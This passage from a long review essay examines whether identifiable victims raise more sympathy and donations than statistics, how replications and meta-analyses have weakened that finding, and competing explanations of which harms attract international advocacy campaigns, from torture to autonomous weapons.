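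*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,177 American adults. Slovic, who had proposed the rival explanation, was a co-author. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and knowing about the donation question did not change the size of the gap. Suppression should also be easiest for people who control their emotions well, but scores on a questionnaire about such control did not predict who would feel less for the larger group.

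The repeat exposed a weakness in the design. Only 41 per cent of the people who had heard nothing about donating said they had not expected to be asked. Pictures of suffering children look like a charity appeal, so it is hard to create a group that does not expect a request. Hagman and colleagues therefore regrouped everyone by what they said they had expected, but the predicted pattern still did not appear.

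Hagman and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not refute the whole theory of suppression, because Cameron and Payne had reported other experiments as well. Their result does not support limited attention either, since compassion rose with the number of children. The proportion account is the best supported of the four, but only for choices in which people can see how many victims will go unhelped. No experiment reviewed here identifies the cause of the drop from one child to two, which was small when real money was involved.

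### Judging a number alone or beside another

Desvousges and colleagues were testing a survey method, and their conclusion was about surveys. Another paper from their project, *Experimental Contingent Values for Reducing Environmental Damage from Oil Spills*, concluded that contingent valuation does not give accurate values for such losses. That conclusion suited Exxon, which faced a claim based on the method, although Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that the company had not pressured them.

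Economists who defend contingent valuation blame the waterfowl survey itself. It asked shoppers to put a price on a small, temporary loss in a bird population that most of them had never thought about. It also described 200,000 birds as about 2 per cent of the population and the smaller numbers as less than 1 per cent. A sensible reader could conclude that none of the three losses threatened the species and give the same answer to each. Others may have named a sum they would give to any good environmental cause. Similar answers for all three losses would then be weak evidence of how much people felt for the birds.

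A related objection to surveys about human lives is that a number is hard to judge when the reader has nothing to compare it with. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite research in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls. The judgements followed a power curve with an exponent of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. When the researchers stated the same losses as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which made the judgements almost proportional. If a change of units can remove the numbing, the numbing is probably not a fixed limit on human feeling.

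Comparing treatments also gives people a scale for judging the number of lives saved. After the students in Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' third study had set their minimum numbers of lives, they saw the figures for three treatments together and ranked them. One would cut annual deaths from 15,000 to 5,000, another from 160,000 to 145,000 and the third from 290,000 to 270,000. Most students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, so they put the third first even though it prevented only 7 per cent of the deaths from its disease. Only 16 per cent ranked them by the percentage of deaths prevented. The ranking task stated how many lives each treatment would save, which the earlier task had not, so comparison may not fully explain the result.

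Kogut and Ritov's donors also favoured the group once they saw it beside a single child, with 69 per cent choosing it, according to Slovic. But some people still prefer to help in the smaller crisis when the choice is explicit. At the end of the first refugee study, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked whether it was better to save 4,500 people in the small camp or the large one. Although nearly all the students had already agreed that the programmes would save equal numbers, 44 per cent chose the small camp, 14 per cent chose the large one, and 42 per cent had no preference.

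### Slovic's remedy

Campaigners usually conclude from this research that they should focus on a single victim. Slovic favours vivid reporting, and he suggests inviting survivors to tell their stories in the communities that might help. But he does not think the response to mass killing can rely on feeling, which is hard to sustain, is stronger for victims who are nearby or easy to imagine, and gives way to self-interest.

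Slovic uses Darfur as an example in a draft paper in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), the papers of a New York University law seminar. Brian Steidle, a former captain in the US Marines, returned from the region with hundreds of photographs of atrocities and expected their release to bring in troops. He showed them in the news media, in a book and film, and to Congress, but Slovic reports that no serious movement for intervention followed.

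Slovic therefore relies on moral argument and law. The obvious law, the Genocide Convention, already existed. The United Nations adopted it in 1948, but the United States took forty years to ratify it, and then only in a weakened form. Senator William Proxmire made 3,211 speeches in its favour, and ratification came after President Reagan backed the treaty to make amends for visiting a German cemetery where SS officers were buried. A promise to prevent genocide also has little effect if officials can recognise one and still choose to do nothing, as when Secretary of State Colin Powell declared in 2004 that genocide had occurred in Darfur and added that "no new action is dictated by this determination."

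*Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* (Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, 2010) proposes rules that would take effect before numbness sets in. Ten deaths might automatically start a United Nations investigation, for example, and a hundred might give the investigators greater powers. The Security Council could authorise force in advance for atrocities above a certain scale, and national laws could impose sanctions or increase foreign aid without a new vote. Neighbouring countries may grasp a crisis sooner than distant ones, so the votes of three-quarters of African states could be enough to approve sanctions against an African government, even if most of the world's states disagreed. The thresholds are illustrations, and no experiment shows how many deaths it takes for foreign ministry officials to become numb. Slovic and colleagues admit that the more ambitious proposals may be politically unrealistic.

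Their milder proposal is modelled on environmental law. American agencies must publish an environmental impact statement before they start a project that could do serious damage, but the law does not forbid the project. A treaty could similarly require governments to respond to a genocide by publishing a plan that weighs the costs and benefits of different kinds of intervention. A government that did nothing would have to justify its inaction regularly.

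Publication might also rouse the public. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, recalled that an American official working on a planning exercise called him and estimated that it would take the deaths of 85,000 Rwandans to justify risking the life of one American soldier. Slovic thinks voters who saw such a calculation would be outraged and might press their government to act. He concedes that the reports could become an excuse for delay while the killing continued, so he wants the duty to deliberate to supplement the existing duties to act.

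The experiments with Rokia give reason to doubt that deliberation is enough, since doing arithmetic lowered gifts to her without raising gifts to the hungry millions. A duty to deliberate would probably have to make officials compare intervention with inaction, as in the choice between one child and seven, and defend their decision in public.

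## Two explanations of why some harms attract international campaigns

Slovic set out to explain inaction during genocides. Political scientists who study campaigns ask more broadly why torture and apartheid drew organised opposition in dozens of countries, while other harms, some just as serious, drew hardly any. One explanation is that the difference lies in the harm itself, in who suffers and whether anyone is clearly to blame. The other is that a few influential organisations choose the causes, for reasons that may have little to do with how the public feels.

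### Bodily harm and a short causal chain

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the first explanation in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). They studied transnational advocacy networks, in which campaigners, organisations and officials in several countries work together for a cause. A typical campaign begins with a group whose government ignores or represses it. The group appeals to allies abroad, who persuade other governments and international bodies to pressure that government. Keck and Sikkink call this the boomerang pattern.

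Two kinds of issue stood out in successful campaigns. One was bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially when a short, clear causal chain linked the harm to someone responsible. The other was legal equality of opportunity, as in the campaigns for women's suffrage and against apartheid.

When a torturer injures a prisoner on a government's orders, the causal chain has only one or two steps. It is much longer when a child goes hungry because foreign lenders demanded budget cuts and a ministry then ended a food subsidy. Campaigners can sometimes present a shorter chain. In the 1970s, critics of infant formula had public health data showing that companies' sales promotion discouraged breastfeeding and that careless bottle-feeding contributed to infant deaths. A Swiss group shortened this argument to "Nestlé Kills Babies", the title of its pamphlet.

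Keck and Sikkink explain the pattern through norms, meaning shared standards of proper behaviour. In a passage quoted by Price (2003) in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, they write that these issues speak to beliefs or experiences that "transcend a specific cultural or political context". A network has to persuade people with different religions, laws and histories, and if nearly all of them already think it wrong to injure the innocent, the campaign does not have to convince them of this first. This argument does not depend on how many victims there are or whether anyone knows their names.

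People can still disagree about what counts as harm. Keck and Sikkink compare two campaigns involving Western missionaries. The campaign against footbinding in China won over Chinese reformers and succeeded. The campaign against female circumcision in colonial Kenya failed in the 1920s and 1930s because many Kikuyu saw the practice as a girl's entry into adulthood and the campaign as an attack on their culture.

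Keck and Sikkink discuss psychology mainly when they describe tactics. Networks collect testimony from victims because a personal story can move an audience that a technical report would not. But networks also threaten a government's aid or trade and hold it to promises it has already made, and neither tactic requires sympathy for the victims. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) are similarly cautious in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, writing that affect and empathy "may also be deeply involved" in persuasion. They use psychological research for a different argument, that leaders adopt norms because they want to belong and to think well of themselves. Because this explanation depends on officials fearing disapproval, it would hold even if the public felt no sympathy.

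The evidence for this pattern comes largely from campaigns that succeeded. Suppose that 80 of every 100 grievances in the world involve bodily harm, and that a tenth of all grievances lead to successful campaigns, whatever their subject. Eight of the ten successes would then involve bodily harm, even though bodily harm made success no more likely. Researchers would have to count the failures too to rule this out. Price credits Keck and Sikkink with examining some failed campaigns, but accepts that the field has not done so systematically.

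### From sympathy to a treaty

Later readers have added the psychological explanation, joining the donation experiments to Keck and Sikkink's pattern through a chain of four links.

| Link | Evidence that would test it | Can a donation experiment supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A known victim raises sympathy | Feelings reported after reading about known or anonymous victims | Yes |
| Sympathy raises support | Gifts, votes, letters to politicians, years of membership | Only for gifts |
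| Support moves organisations | The causes that organisations adopt, compared with those the public cares about | No |
| Organisations move states | The policies of similar states with and without a campaign | No |

Sikkink has since moved towards psychology as well. In *International Norms, Moral Psychology, and Neuroscience*, Price and Sikkink (2021) urge scholars of norms to learn from research on moral judgement, and their references include Schelling's essay and a meta-analysis of the identifiable victim effect. They concede that their field has not satisfactorily explained why some norms prevail over others. They propose a programme of research but do not provide evidence that the four links hold.

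The experiments vary what people know about the victims and keep the type of harm the same, whereas Keck and Sikkink compare different types of harm. Donors who read about Rokia and donors who read the statistics, for example, were all reading about hunger. Victims of other harms can also be identifiable, as the American debate over free trade showed. The psychology can therefore explain Keck and Sikkink's pattern only if identifying a victim helps a cause more when the harm is bodily. The closest evidence is that a photograph helped Kogut and Ritov's gifted children only if they were poor, but missing a study programme is not bodily harm.

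The second link also goes beyond the evidence. A participant who gives away two of the five dollars a researcher has just handed over makes one small sacrifice. A campaign needs people who will pay a subscription for years or change their vote, and a gift in the laboratory is weak evidence of whether they will.

At the third link, organisations need not follow the public, and some influential networks have hardly relied on it. Price describes Matthew Evangelista's research on scientists in several countries who worked from the 1950s onwards to prevent a nuclear war. Their knowledge gave them access to Soviet leaders, and Evangelista credits them with influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. The scientists were concerned with statistical victims and had to persuade a small number of officials.

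The fourth link depends heavily on the government. In the research that Price reviews, campaigns tend to succeed where leaders care about their country's reputation and where organised groups inside the country take up the cause. Success may also depend on who is in office, as several campaigns of the 1990s benefited from left-of-centre governments across the Western democracies.

Finnemore and Sikkink add that the process can speed up without further public feeling. They estimate that a norm rarely spreads quickly until about a third of states accept it. Other states then join under pressure from their peers, even without a domestic movement calling for it. For example, about 60 states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the treaty by the end of the year.

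A lack of numbers can be a handicap inside an international bureaucracy. Finnemore and Sikkink report that economists at the World Bank resisted projects to meet basic human needs because nobody could quantify many of the costs and benefits. A campaign that left out its statistics because of the donation experiments' findings would have done badly there.

Even if all four links are real, the effect can weaken greatly along the chain. Suppose each link is a correlation of 0.3, the size of the correlation between distress and giving in Kogut and Ritov's second study, and each step affects only the next. The correlation between having a known victim and a change in state policy would then be 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. This calculation is only an illustration, and a threshold such as the one Finnemore and Sikkink describe could make a small effect matter more. But a large effect on donations would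 not by itself imply a noticeable effect on treaties.

### The organisations that choose

The political scientist Clifford Bob thinks Keck and Sikkink pass too quickly over how victims come to join an international network. They treat victims and international organisations as members of one network, although most victims never join one. *New human rights issues* (Bob, 2009) divides the process into four stages. A group first presents its grievance as a violation of rights. It must then persuade a major organisation to adopt the issue. That organisation and its allies promote the new norm to governments, and finally someone must put the norm into practice in each country.

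Bob calls the organisations at the second stage gatekeepers. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch have the staff to document abuses, a reputation for accuracy, and access to journalists and officials. When one of them takes up an issue, others take it seriously. According to a study that Price reviews, "disappearances" did not even have a name as a kind of abuse until Amnesty addressed them.

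Bob's best evidence is that international human rights organisations long neglected South Asia's Dalits, once called untouchables, who number about 160 million in India and another 90 million elsewhere. The organisations also began responding to the abuse of disabled people only recently. Both groups suffer physical abuse and discrimination, so they fit both of Keck and Sikkink's categories. Keck and Sikkink could reply that the causal chain is unclear when the abusers are neighbours, employers or relatives, since the typical target in their account is a government. That might explain why these groups had more difficulty attracting international support, but many disabled people live in state institutions, where the responsible party is easy to identify.

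Bob also notes that an organisation sometimes chooses a problem first and then looks for victims who exemplify it. A researcher who later studied the publicity would find moving stories of known individuals and might wrongly conclude that those stories had prompted the campaign. Bob does not claim to have proved the four-stage model and leaves the testing to others.

Charli Carpenter, also a political scientist, asked the gatekeepers directly. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and colleagues held focus groups with practitioners in human security, the field concerned with protecting people, rather than states, from violence and deprivation. The participants mentioned five sets of factors: the person or group promoting an issue, the organisation considering it, the wider political context, the attributes of the issue, and relations among the organisations in the network.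 When they assessed particular issues that somebody might propose, they most consistently mentioned the attributes of the issue and relations within the network.

This partly supports Keck and Sikkink, since practitioners do consider the kind of harm involved. But Carpenter and colleagues argue that relations within the network also shape how practitioners see an issue's attributes. An organisation may wonder whether an ally already covers the subject, or whether a new demand would undermine an existing campaign. A problem that looks hopeless or eccentric when an unknown activist describes it may look different once a respected partner endorses it.

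A lack of innocence does not easily explain some of Carpenter's other cases. Children born of wartime rape are as innocent as any victims, yet Carpenter found that the main child protection organisations had not made them a distinct cause. Human rights organisations also declined to campaign against infant male circumcision, which its opponents describe as a permanent injury to babies who cannot consent. Keck and Sikkink can account for the circumcision case, because many cultures do not regard the practice as harm, but they have more difficulty explaining the case of children born of wartime rape.

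A weakness of focus groups is that they record the reasons people give. Loewenstein and Small argued that someone who feels moved readily finds reasons to help. A campaigner moved by one victim's story might sincerely attribute the decision to mandates and coalitions.

Comparing similar problems avoids that difficulty. *What explains advocacy success in setting global agendas?* (Gneiting, 2016) summarises research on three pairs of health problems that do similar amounts of harm but have received unequal attention. Tobacco has received more attention than alcohol, maternal deaths more than newborn deaths, and tuberculosis more than pneumonia. Newborn babies are among the most vulnerable people, and pneumonia is a leading killer of small children, so in the last two pairs the less helpless victims received more attention.

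The contrast between tobacco and alcohol fits Keck and Sikkink's explanation better. Gneiting points out that smoking causes disease more directly and that no amount of it is healthy, which made the tobacco industry easier to cast as a villain. The campaigners' decisions also mattered. They presented smoking as a public health problem instead of a personal choice, made an economic case to governments, and kept the industry out of their network. A few years before governments agreed a treaty on tobacco control, most people thought one was highly unrealistic. Gneiting and the other researchers identified ten factors, including leadership, funding, opponents, severity and the people affected. With ten factors and only three pairs to compare, researchers could explain almost any outcome afterwards, so the comparison is more useful for ruling out a single cause than for ranking several.

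### A campaign before there were victims

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which could select and attack targets without human control, is the hardest case for an explanation based on known victims. Carpenter describes the campaign in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. The activists behind a small group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had been warning about the weapons since 2004, but established organisations virtually ignored them. In 2012, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. Thirty organisations sent people to a conference in London the following April, just before the campaign's public launch, and the United Nations held a meeting on the subject in 2014.

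Campaigners set out to ban fully autonomous weapons even though these weapons had no victims, let alone an identifiable one like Jessica McClure. As Carpenter emphasises, the weapons did not yet exist and the public had barely heard of them. Critics already said that depleted uranium munitions were harming the health of thousands of people in war zones, and drone strikes were already a prominent public issue.

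In 2012 one central organisation changed its position, and the others followed almost at once. Bob and Carpenter would expect that sequence. If sympathy for known victims had driven the choice, campaigns against depleted uranium or drones should have come first.

Keck and Sikkink's argument fits the case of autonomous weapons better than the psychological one does. The imagined victims are civilians who would suffer bodily harm, and the norm against killing civilians is widely shared. Depleted uranium has a long causal chain, from dust on a battlefield to an illness years later that may have other causes. Drones carry missiles that armies may lawfully fire from ordinary aircraft, so it is easier to object to particular strikes than to the weapon. Price finds that new norms do better when campaigners can graft them onto accepted ones, and a ban on autonomous weapons could build on existing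 law about protecting civilians. However, autonomous weapons lacked a short causal chain to a culprit. Human Rights Watch complained, among other things, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such a weapon did.

Feeling may also have played some part. "Killer robots" is a frightening phrase, and decades of films had shown people what such machines might look like. A vivid threat can arouse feeling without a known victim, but that feeling is fear for oneself or for people in general, which the experiments on Rokia and the sick children did not measure. It is also unclear from this case why Human Rights Watch changed its mind. A coalition's rapid growth does not show that states will agree to a ban, although governments have occasionally banned a weapon before it hurt anyone.

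### What to expect of a new issue

The two explanations lead to different expectations about a cause that is only now looking for support.

| Question | If the harm decides | If central organisations decide |
|---|---|---|
| When will a large campaign form? | After an injury with vulnerable victims and a clear culprit | After a central organisation endorses the issue, with or without an injury |
| Which of two equally serious problems will campaigners choose? | The one with the more vulnerable victims and the shorter causal chain | The one that suits the organisations' mandates and their allies' work |
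| What if the central organisations decline? | The victims attract support anyway | The issue stays marginal |
| What should its promoters do first? | Document victims and show who is responsible | Win over one organisation that others follow |

The two explanations can overlap in practice. A gatekeeper may choose a cause because its victims are sympathetic, expecting donors to respond. That expectation could shape the agenda for years even if it were wrong, so a failure to replicate the experiments would not prove that campaigners ignore sympathy. The informative cases are those in which the explanations lead to different predictions, and the few described here mostly support the gatekeeper explanation of when a campaign forms. A clear causal chain and an existing norm seem to matter more than the victims' vulnerability in determining which problem a campaign addresses.

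Gatekeepers may also be losing some of their power. Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, count more than twenty permanent digital campaigning organisations, such as Avaaz and MoveOn, with over 18 million members in total. These groups test their messages on members and find out which campaigns are most popular. Some organisations, including Greenpeace, encourage supporters to start their own petitions. If members' clicks determine which causes grow, a sympathetic victim could matter more than in the years Keck and Sikkink studied, because an issue can now reach millions of people without Amnesty's approval.

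Other changes point the opposite way. Hall and colleagues describe human rights advocates who now spend less effort on governments and public campaigns, and more on informal work with the independent experts who interpret treaties for the United Nations. That work depends mostly on personal and professional ties, and the public may never hear of it. Opponents have organised too, and CitizenGo, a conservative campaigning group that copied the methods of progressive groups, also has 18 million members. Restrictions on foreign funding for non-governmental organisations, now found in 130 countries, can cut a local group off from the allies it needs, however sympathetic its members are.

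Hall and colleagues say that several questions still need research, including who sets the agenda inside a network. Researchers have not yet run the most important test of either explanation. They would need to draw a large sample of grievances before knowing which ones will succeed, record the victims, the causal chain and the gatekeepers' decisions for each, and follow them for years.

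## Whether the laboratory effects hold up when retested

The donation experiments test only the first steps by which a victim's face might lead to a change in state policy. But researchers can repeat them, unlike the campaign against apartheid. Others have now done so many times, often with far larger samples than the originals, and most of the retests have found little or no extra help for an identified victim.

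### The average of the published experiments

Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results from 22 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives more weight to more precise studies. The correlation between identifying a victim and the help people gave was 0.05, equivalent to a standardised difference (d) of about 0.1. If that estimate is right, a randomly chosen person who saw an identified victim would give more than a randomly chosen person who saw an anonymous one about 53 per cent of the time. Small and Loewenstein's laboratory experiment had a d of about 0.6.

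The effect was reliable mainly when the appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need. The appeal for Rokia closely matches these conditions. But 41 results are few for identifying so many conditions, and some may have emerged by chance.

A d of 0.1, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05, would still be valuable to a charity. If 4 per cent of the people who receive a fundraising letter send money, an effect that size would raise the figure to nearly 5 per cent, or about a fifth more donors. So it matters a good deal whether the true correlation is 0.05 or practically zero.

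The published average may be too high. In the first Rokia study, about thirty people who had not read a lesson saw each letter. With groups that small, a difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds about half a standard deviation. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, such a study can produce a significant result only when chance exaggerates the effect at least fivefold or so. If journals prefer significant results, published studies will tend to overstate the effect. Larger studies are less prone to this problem, and in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) point out that the three studies with the most statistical power found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004.

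The psychologists Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data using *robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, a method that corrects for missing studies. It combines two kinds of model and gives more weight to the models that fit the data better. One kind estimates how much more likely significant results were to be published, and gives more weight to the kinds of result that are under-represented. The other checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and estimates what a very large study would find. The corrected correlation was 0.002, and the data favoured an average effect of exactly zero over a non-zero one by about fifteen to one.

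Critics object that the method pulls estimates towards zero. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post from Replication Index, explains that the standard settings treat small effects as more likely than large ones and also give a 50 per cent prior probability to an average of exactly zero. When the data are weak, a true effect of 0.20 could be estimated at 0.10 because of the first setting and at 0.05 because of the second. *A meta-analyst should make informed decisions* reports that the method also signalled publication bias in large replication projects where every result had been published. Researchers who plan carefully use bigger samples when they expect smaller effects, so small studies can show larger effects even if nobody has withheld results.

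These criticisms are good reasons not to take the figure of 0.002 literally. Its reported margin runs from 0 to 0.004, but measuring a correlation that precisely by ordinary sampling would take about a million participants, so the narrow margin must come largely from the weight the method places on zero. However, the critics do not explain why the biggest studies found such small effects even before correction. The average correlation is probably below 0.05, but the existing studies cannot show how far below.

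### Rokia and the sick children again

New experiments avoid the argument about corrections. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024), also by Maier, Wong and Feldman, is the failed retest of the Rokia studies listed in FORRT's atlas. They registered their plan in advance and asked participants how much they would give, whereas Small and colleagues had given people five real dollars. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in these hypothetical gifts, and the margin of error allowed for at most 0.3 per cent, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.055. The retest therefore rules out anything like the original gap, but not quite Lee and Feeley's average.

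Majumder and colleagues stayed closer to the original study, the second of Kogut and Ritov's studies of sick children. They recruited 2,003 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules set in advance. About half took part in the four original conditions. Each condition had roughly 230 people, compared with about 26 to 30 in Kogut and Ritov's study.

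The photographs were the ones Kogut and Ritov had used, slightly blurred, but the children now had American names and the drug cost $500,000. The question about money changed most. The Israeli students could name any sum, while the Americans imagined they had just earned $5 and chose a whole number of dollars to give.

| Victims | Average offer in the original (shekels) | Average offer in the retest (dollars, maximum 5) |
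|---|---|---|
| One identified child | 53.0 | 2.75 |
| One anonymous child | 36.1 | 2.85 |
| Eight identified children | 30.0 | 2.72 |
| Eight anonymous children | 45.4 | 2.70 |

In the retest, all four averages fall within 15 cents of one another, and the average offer for the single identified child was slightly lower than for the single anonymous one. The original averages were much further apart, but in three of the four groups the standard deviation of individual offers was larger than the average, so a few very generous students could have produced much of the pattern.

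Kogut and Ritov had attributed the single child's advantage to distress. In the retest, American participants who felt more distressed did offer more money, but average distress and sympathy were about the same in all four conditions. The retest therefore reproduced neither the effect nor its proposed cause.

Majumder and colleagues also told some participants that the identified children were American or Russian. Offers averaged $2.94 for one American child and $2.80 for eight, but $2.58 for one Russian child and $2.22 for eight. The overall difference between nationalities was modest (d = 0.24) but statistically clear. This shows that participants had noticed the children's nationality, and that the five-dollar scale could detect a difference of the size researchers were hoping to find.

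### Gifts of real money

Two large experiments with real money also found no advantage for an identifiable victim. In the larger one, reported in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (Lesner and Rasmussen, 2014), a charity sent ordinary fundraising letters to 25,797 past donors, asking some to help one identifiable victim and others to help a statistical victim. The letter about the identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations. An experiment of that size could probably have detected a rise from 4 to 5 per cent in the share of people donating. Past donors may need less persuading than strangers, so the result might not apply to people who have never given.

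Lesner and Rasmussen also tracked the same donors' gifts to the charity's other appeals and found some evidence that a letter for one campaign reduced giving to others. A moving appeal that succeeds may therefore redirect money that people would have given anyway.

In *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the identifiable victim effect but did not find it. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the design and agreed to publish the study before anyone knew the results. In its two experiments, 3,671 participants chose between two ways of dividing money between themselves and a real child in poverty.

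The researchers wanted to know whether people help an identified child out of concern or to avoid feeling guilty. Some participants could see how each option would affect the child, while others had to ask for that information. A person who gives only to avoid guilt may prefer not to ask, because it is easier to take the larger payment without knowing how that affects the child.

In the first experiment, known and unknown children differed only in whether the researchers had already drawn the child's number, much as in Small and Loewenstein's experiments. In the second, some participants also saw the child's photograph, name, age, gender and nationality. As predicted, people gave less to unknown children when they could avoid learning the consequences. But known children received no more than unknown ones even when the consequences were visible, so there was no extra generosity to attribute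 to guilt or concern.

Asking people to choose between two fixed options is a cruder measure of generosity than letting them name a sum, and it could miss a slight increase. Still, the first experiment is the closest large retest of Small and Loewenstein's work, which provided the cleanest evidence for the effect.

A broader review reached the same conclusion in July 2026. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup*, a preprint by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam. They estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of publications on giving are replications, and that about 60 per cent of those replications reach the same conclusion as the original study. Among the papers whose statistics they could check automatically, 13 per cent contained an error that changed whether a result was significant,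 and 70 per cent of those errors favoured the paper's hypothesis.

Bekkers and colleagues list the identifiable victim effect among the findings that did not hold up, citing field experiments and a registered report. These may well include the two studies just described, so the review adds little independent evidence about the effect. It is more useful as a comparison, because other findings about giving did hold up, including that asking people directly and promising to match their gifts both raise more money.

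### One victim or many

The evidence on compassion fade is more divided. In *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, Saeri, Slattery and colleagues (2022) examined 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies and named "emphasising individual beneficiaries" as one of the four best-supported ways to raise donations. They based this on *Helping one or helping many*, a summary of 41 studies that found a correlation of −0.11 between group size and help received. This is equivalent to a d of about 0.2, twice Lee and Feeley's figure. Saeri and colleagues last searched for reviews in March 2021, before the retests of the Rokia and sick-children experiments appeared.

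According to the same summary, helping fell less for severe, certain problems such as famine than for minor, uncertain ones such as a lack of schoolbooks. This fits poorly with Slovic's account of genocide, which depends on compassion failing when the harm is at its worst.

Later studies conflict on whether people help less when there are more victims. Majumder and colleagues list several that found no preference for a single victim, including one in which people gave more help to three adults than to one and another in which people gave away a larger share of their money when more children were affected. But one of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* found that people were less willing to donate as the number of victims rose.

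Whether donors see one appeal or several may explain some of the disagreement. *Helping one or helping many* left out experiments in which donors could compare groups of different sizes. Such comparisons often reverse the result, as Kogut and Ritov found. Hsee and others found that people who saw both appeals offered about twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100, while people who saw only one offered about the same for either. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, presented medical projects both alone and in pairs across ten studies with 9,187 participants. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, reports that comparison turned a preference for one identified patient into a preference for several unidentified ones.

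Meier tested the same idea on real donations, using more than 60,000 projects on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. Visitors browse the projects in a grid, so they can compare many requests at once. Meier used software to count the people in each project's main picture, then compared projects in the same category that had similar descriptions. Projects that pictured more people raised at least as much money as the others, and in some analyses they raised more.

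This is evidence against a strong form of compassion fade, but it does not come from an experiment. A picture of five relatives may accompany a request for one sick child, so the number of people shown is a poor measure of the number who need help. A large family may also have more friends to ask, and many donors presumably arrive through a link from someone they know, without comparing the project with anything else. Meier's data show that picturing several people does not noticeably hurt a real appeal, but not that donors feel more for a larger group.

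### How much the defenders' replies explain

Maier's and Majumder's teams both used imaginary gifts, but that does not easily explain why they failed to repeat the original findings. Defenders of those findings can argue that people who give nothing up may claim to be generous whoever the victim is. But Kogut and Ritov's second study also used imaginary gifts, and it found the effect that Majumder and colleagues could not. The fundraising letters and the registered report involved real money. In another study on Majumder and colleagues' list, Swedes showed a sign of the effect in what they said they would give but none in what they actually gave, which is the opposite of what the defenders' argument predicts.

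A better reply is that the retests did not move people enough. Some of the photographs were blurred, and participants who click through surveys for pay may barely look at them. Many of Majumder and colleagues' participants also offered the full $5, including about 36 per cent of those who saw an identified American child, so stronger feelings could not have increased their gifts. Short online materials do seem weak at changing feelings. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* reports that brief exercises could reduce empathy but generally could not increase it.

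The lower offers for Russian children count against this reply, since a measure too weak to detect anything should have missed that difference too. Paid online participants can evidently show biases about charity, because Chan and Feldman's registered report, *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025), reproduced several other biases in giving among 1,403 Mechanical Turk workers, such as favouring one's own group and avoiding charities that seem wasteful. But some of these were preferences between charities, which are easier to detect than a difference between two groups of people who each see one appeal.

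The experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking* address the problem of weak materials most directly, because the researchers measured emotion as well as willingness to donate. A photograph and description of a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to give. The same happened when the researchers tried to strengthen the materials by asking people to form a mental image of the child. In a further experiment, a personal letter from parents to their child, a cancer patient, aroused more emotion than a description of a hospital's work, yet people who read the letter were less willing to donate. In these experiments, identifying a victim increased sympathy, but the added sympathy did not lead to more support.

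After decades of photographs of hungry children, people may also have learned to recognise these appeals and resist them, much as participants in the first Rokia study gave less after a short lesson about the effect. But the "poster child" was already a familiar device when Jenni and Loewenstein wrote about it in 1997, and later experiments still found an effect. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing audiences that have seen many such appeals with audiences that have seen few. If this explanation is correct, the technique would no longer work on the audiences campaigners most want to reach.

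An average near zero could also conceal real effects in particular settings. A photograph might raise gifts for a poor child and lower them for an adult whom donors blame for his situation. Majumder and colleagues mention a comparison of countries in which a weak preference for a single victim barely reached significance among Israelis. None of the retests resembles the rescue of Jessica McClure, so they cannot show that a case like hers has no special power. But the original experiments also used brief descriptions and small sums, so if such methods cannot test the power of a famous rescue, their positive results are not evidence for it either.

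### Stories beside statistics

One recent experiment does favour the older advice to tell a story and leave out the numbers. In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) made short videos about a humanitarian crisis and gave viewers the chance to donate. One version used photographs to tell the stories of individuals, another presented data in charts, and a third combined the two. The stories alone raised the most money and the combination raised the least.

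The poor result for the mixed video is relevant to the many charities that combine stories and charts in the hope of getting the benefits of both. It goes further than the Rokia experiments, in which people who received her story with the statistics gave no less than those who received only the statistics. Lee-Robbins and Adar also describe earlier attempts to make charts more moving, such as drawing a separate mark for every victim, which have had at most a very small effect on giving.

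The videos do not isolate the identifiable victim effect, however, because a story differs from a chart in its pictures, pace and how easy it is to follow, as well as in whether the viewer knows who needs help. The films also featured more than one individual, so their success is not evidence for the singularity effect. The results suggest that people respond better to stories than to charts, and a campaign could act on that without assuming that one victim moves people more than many do.

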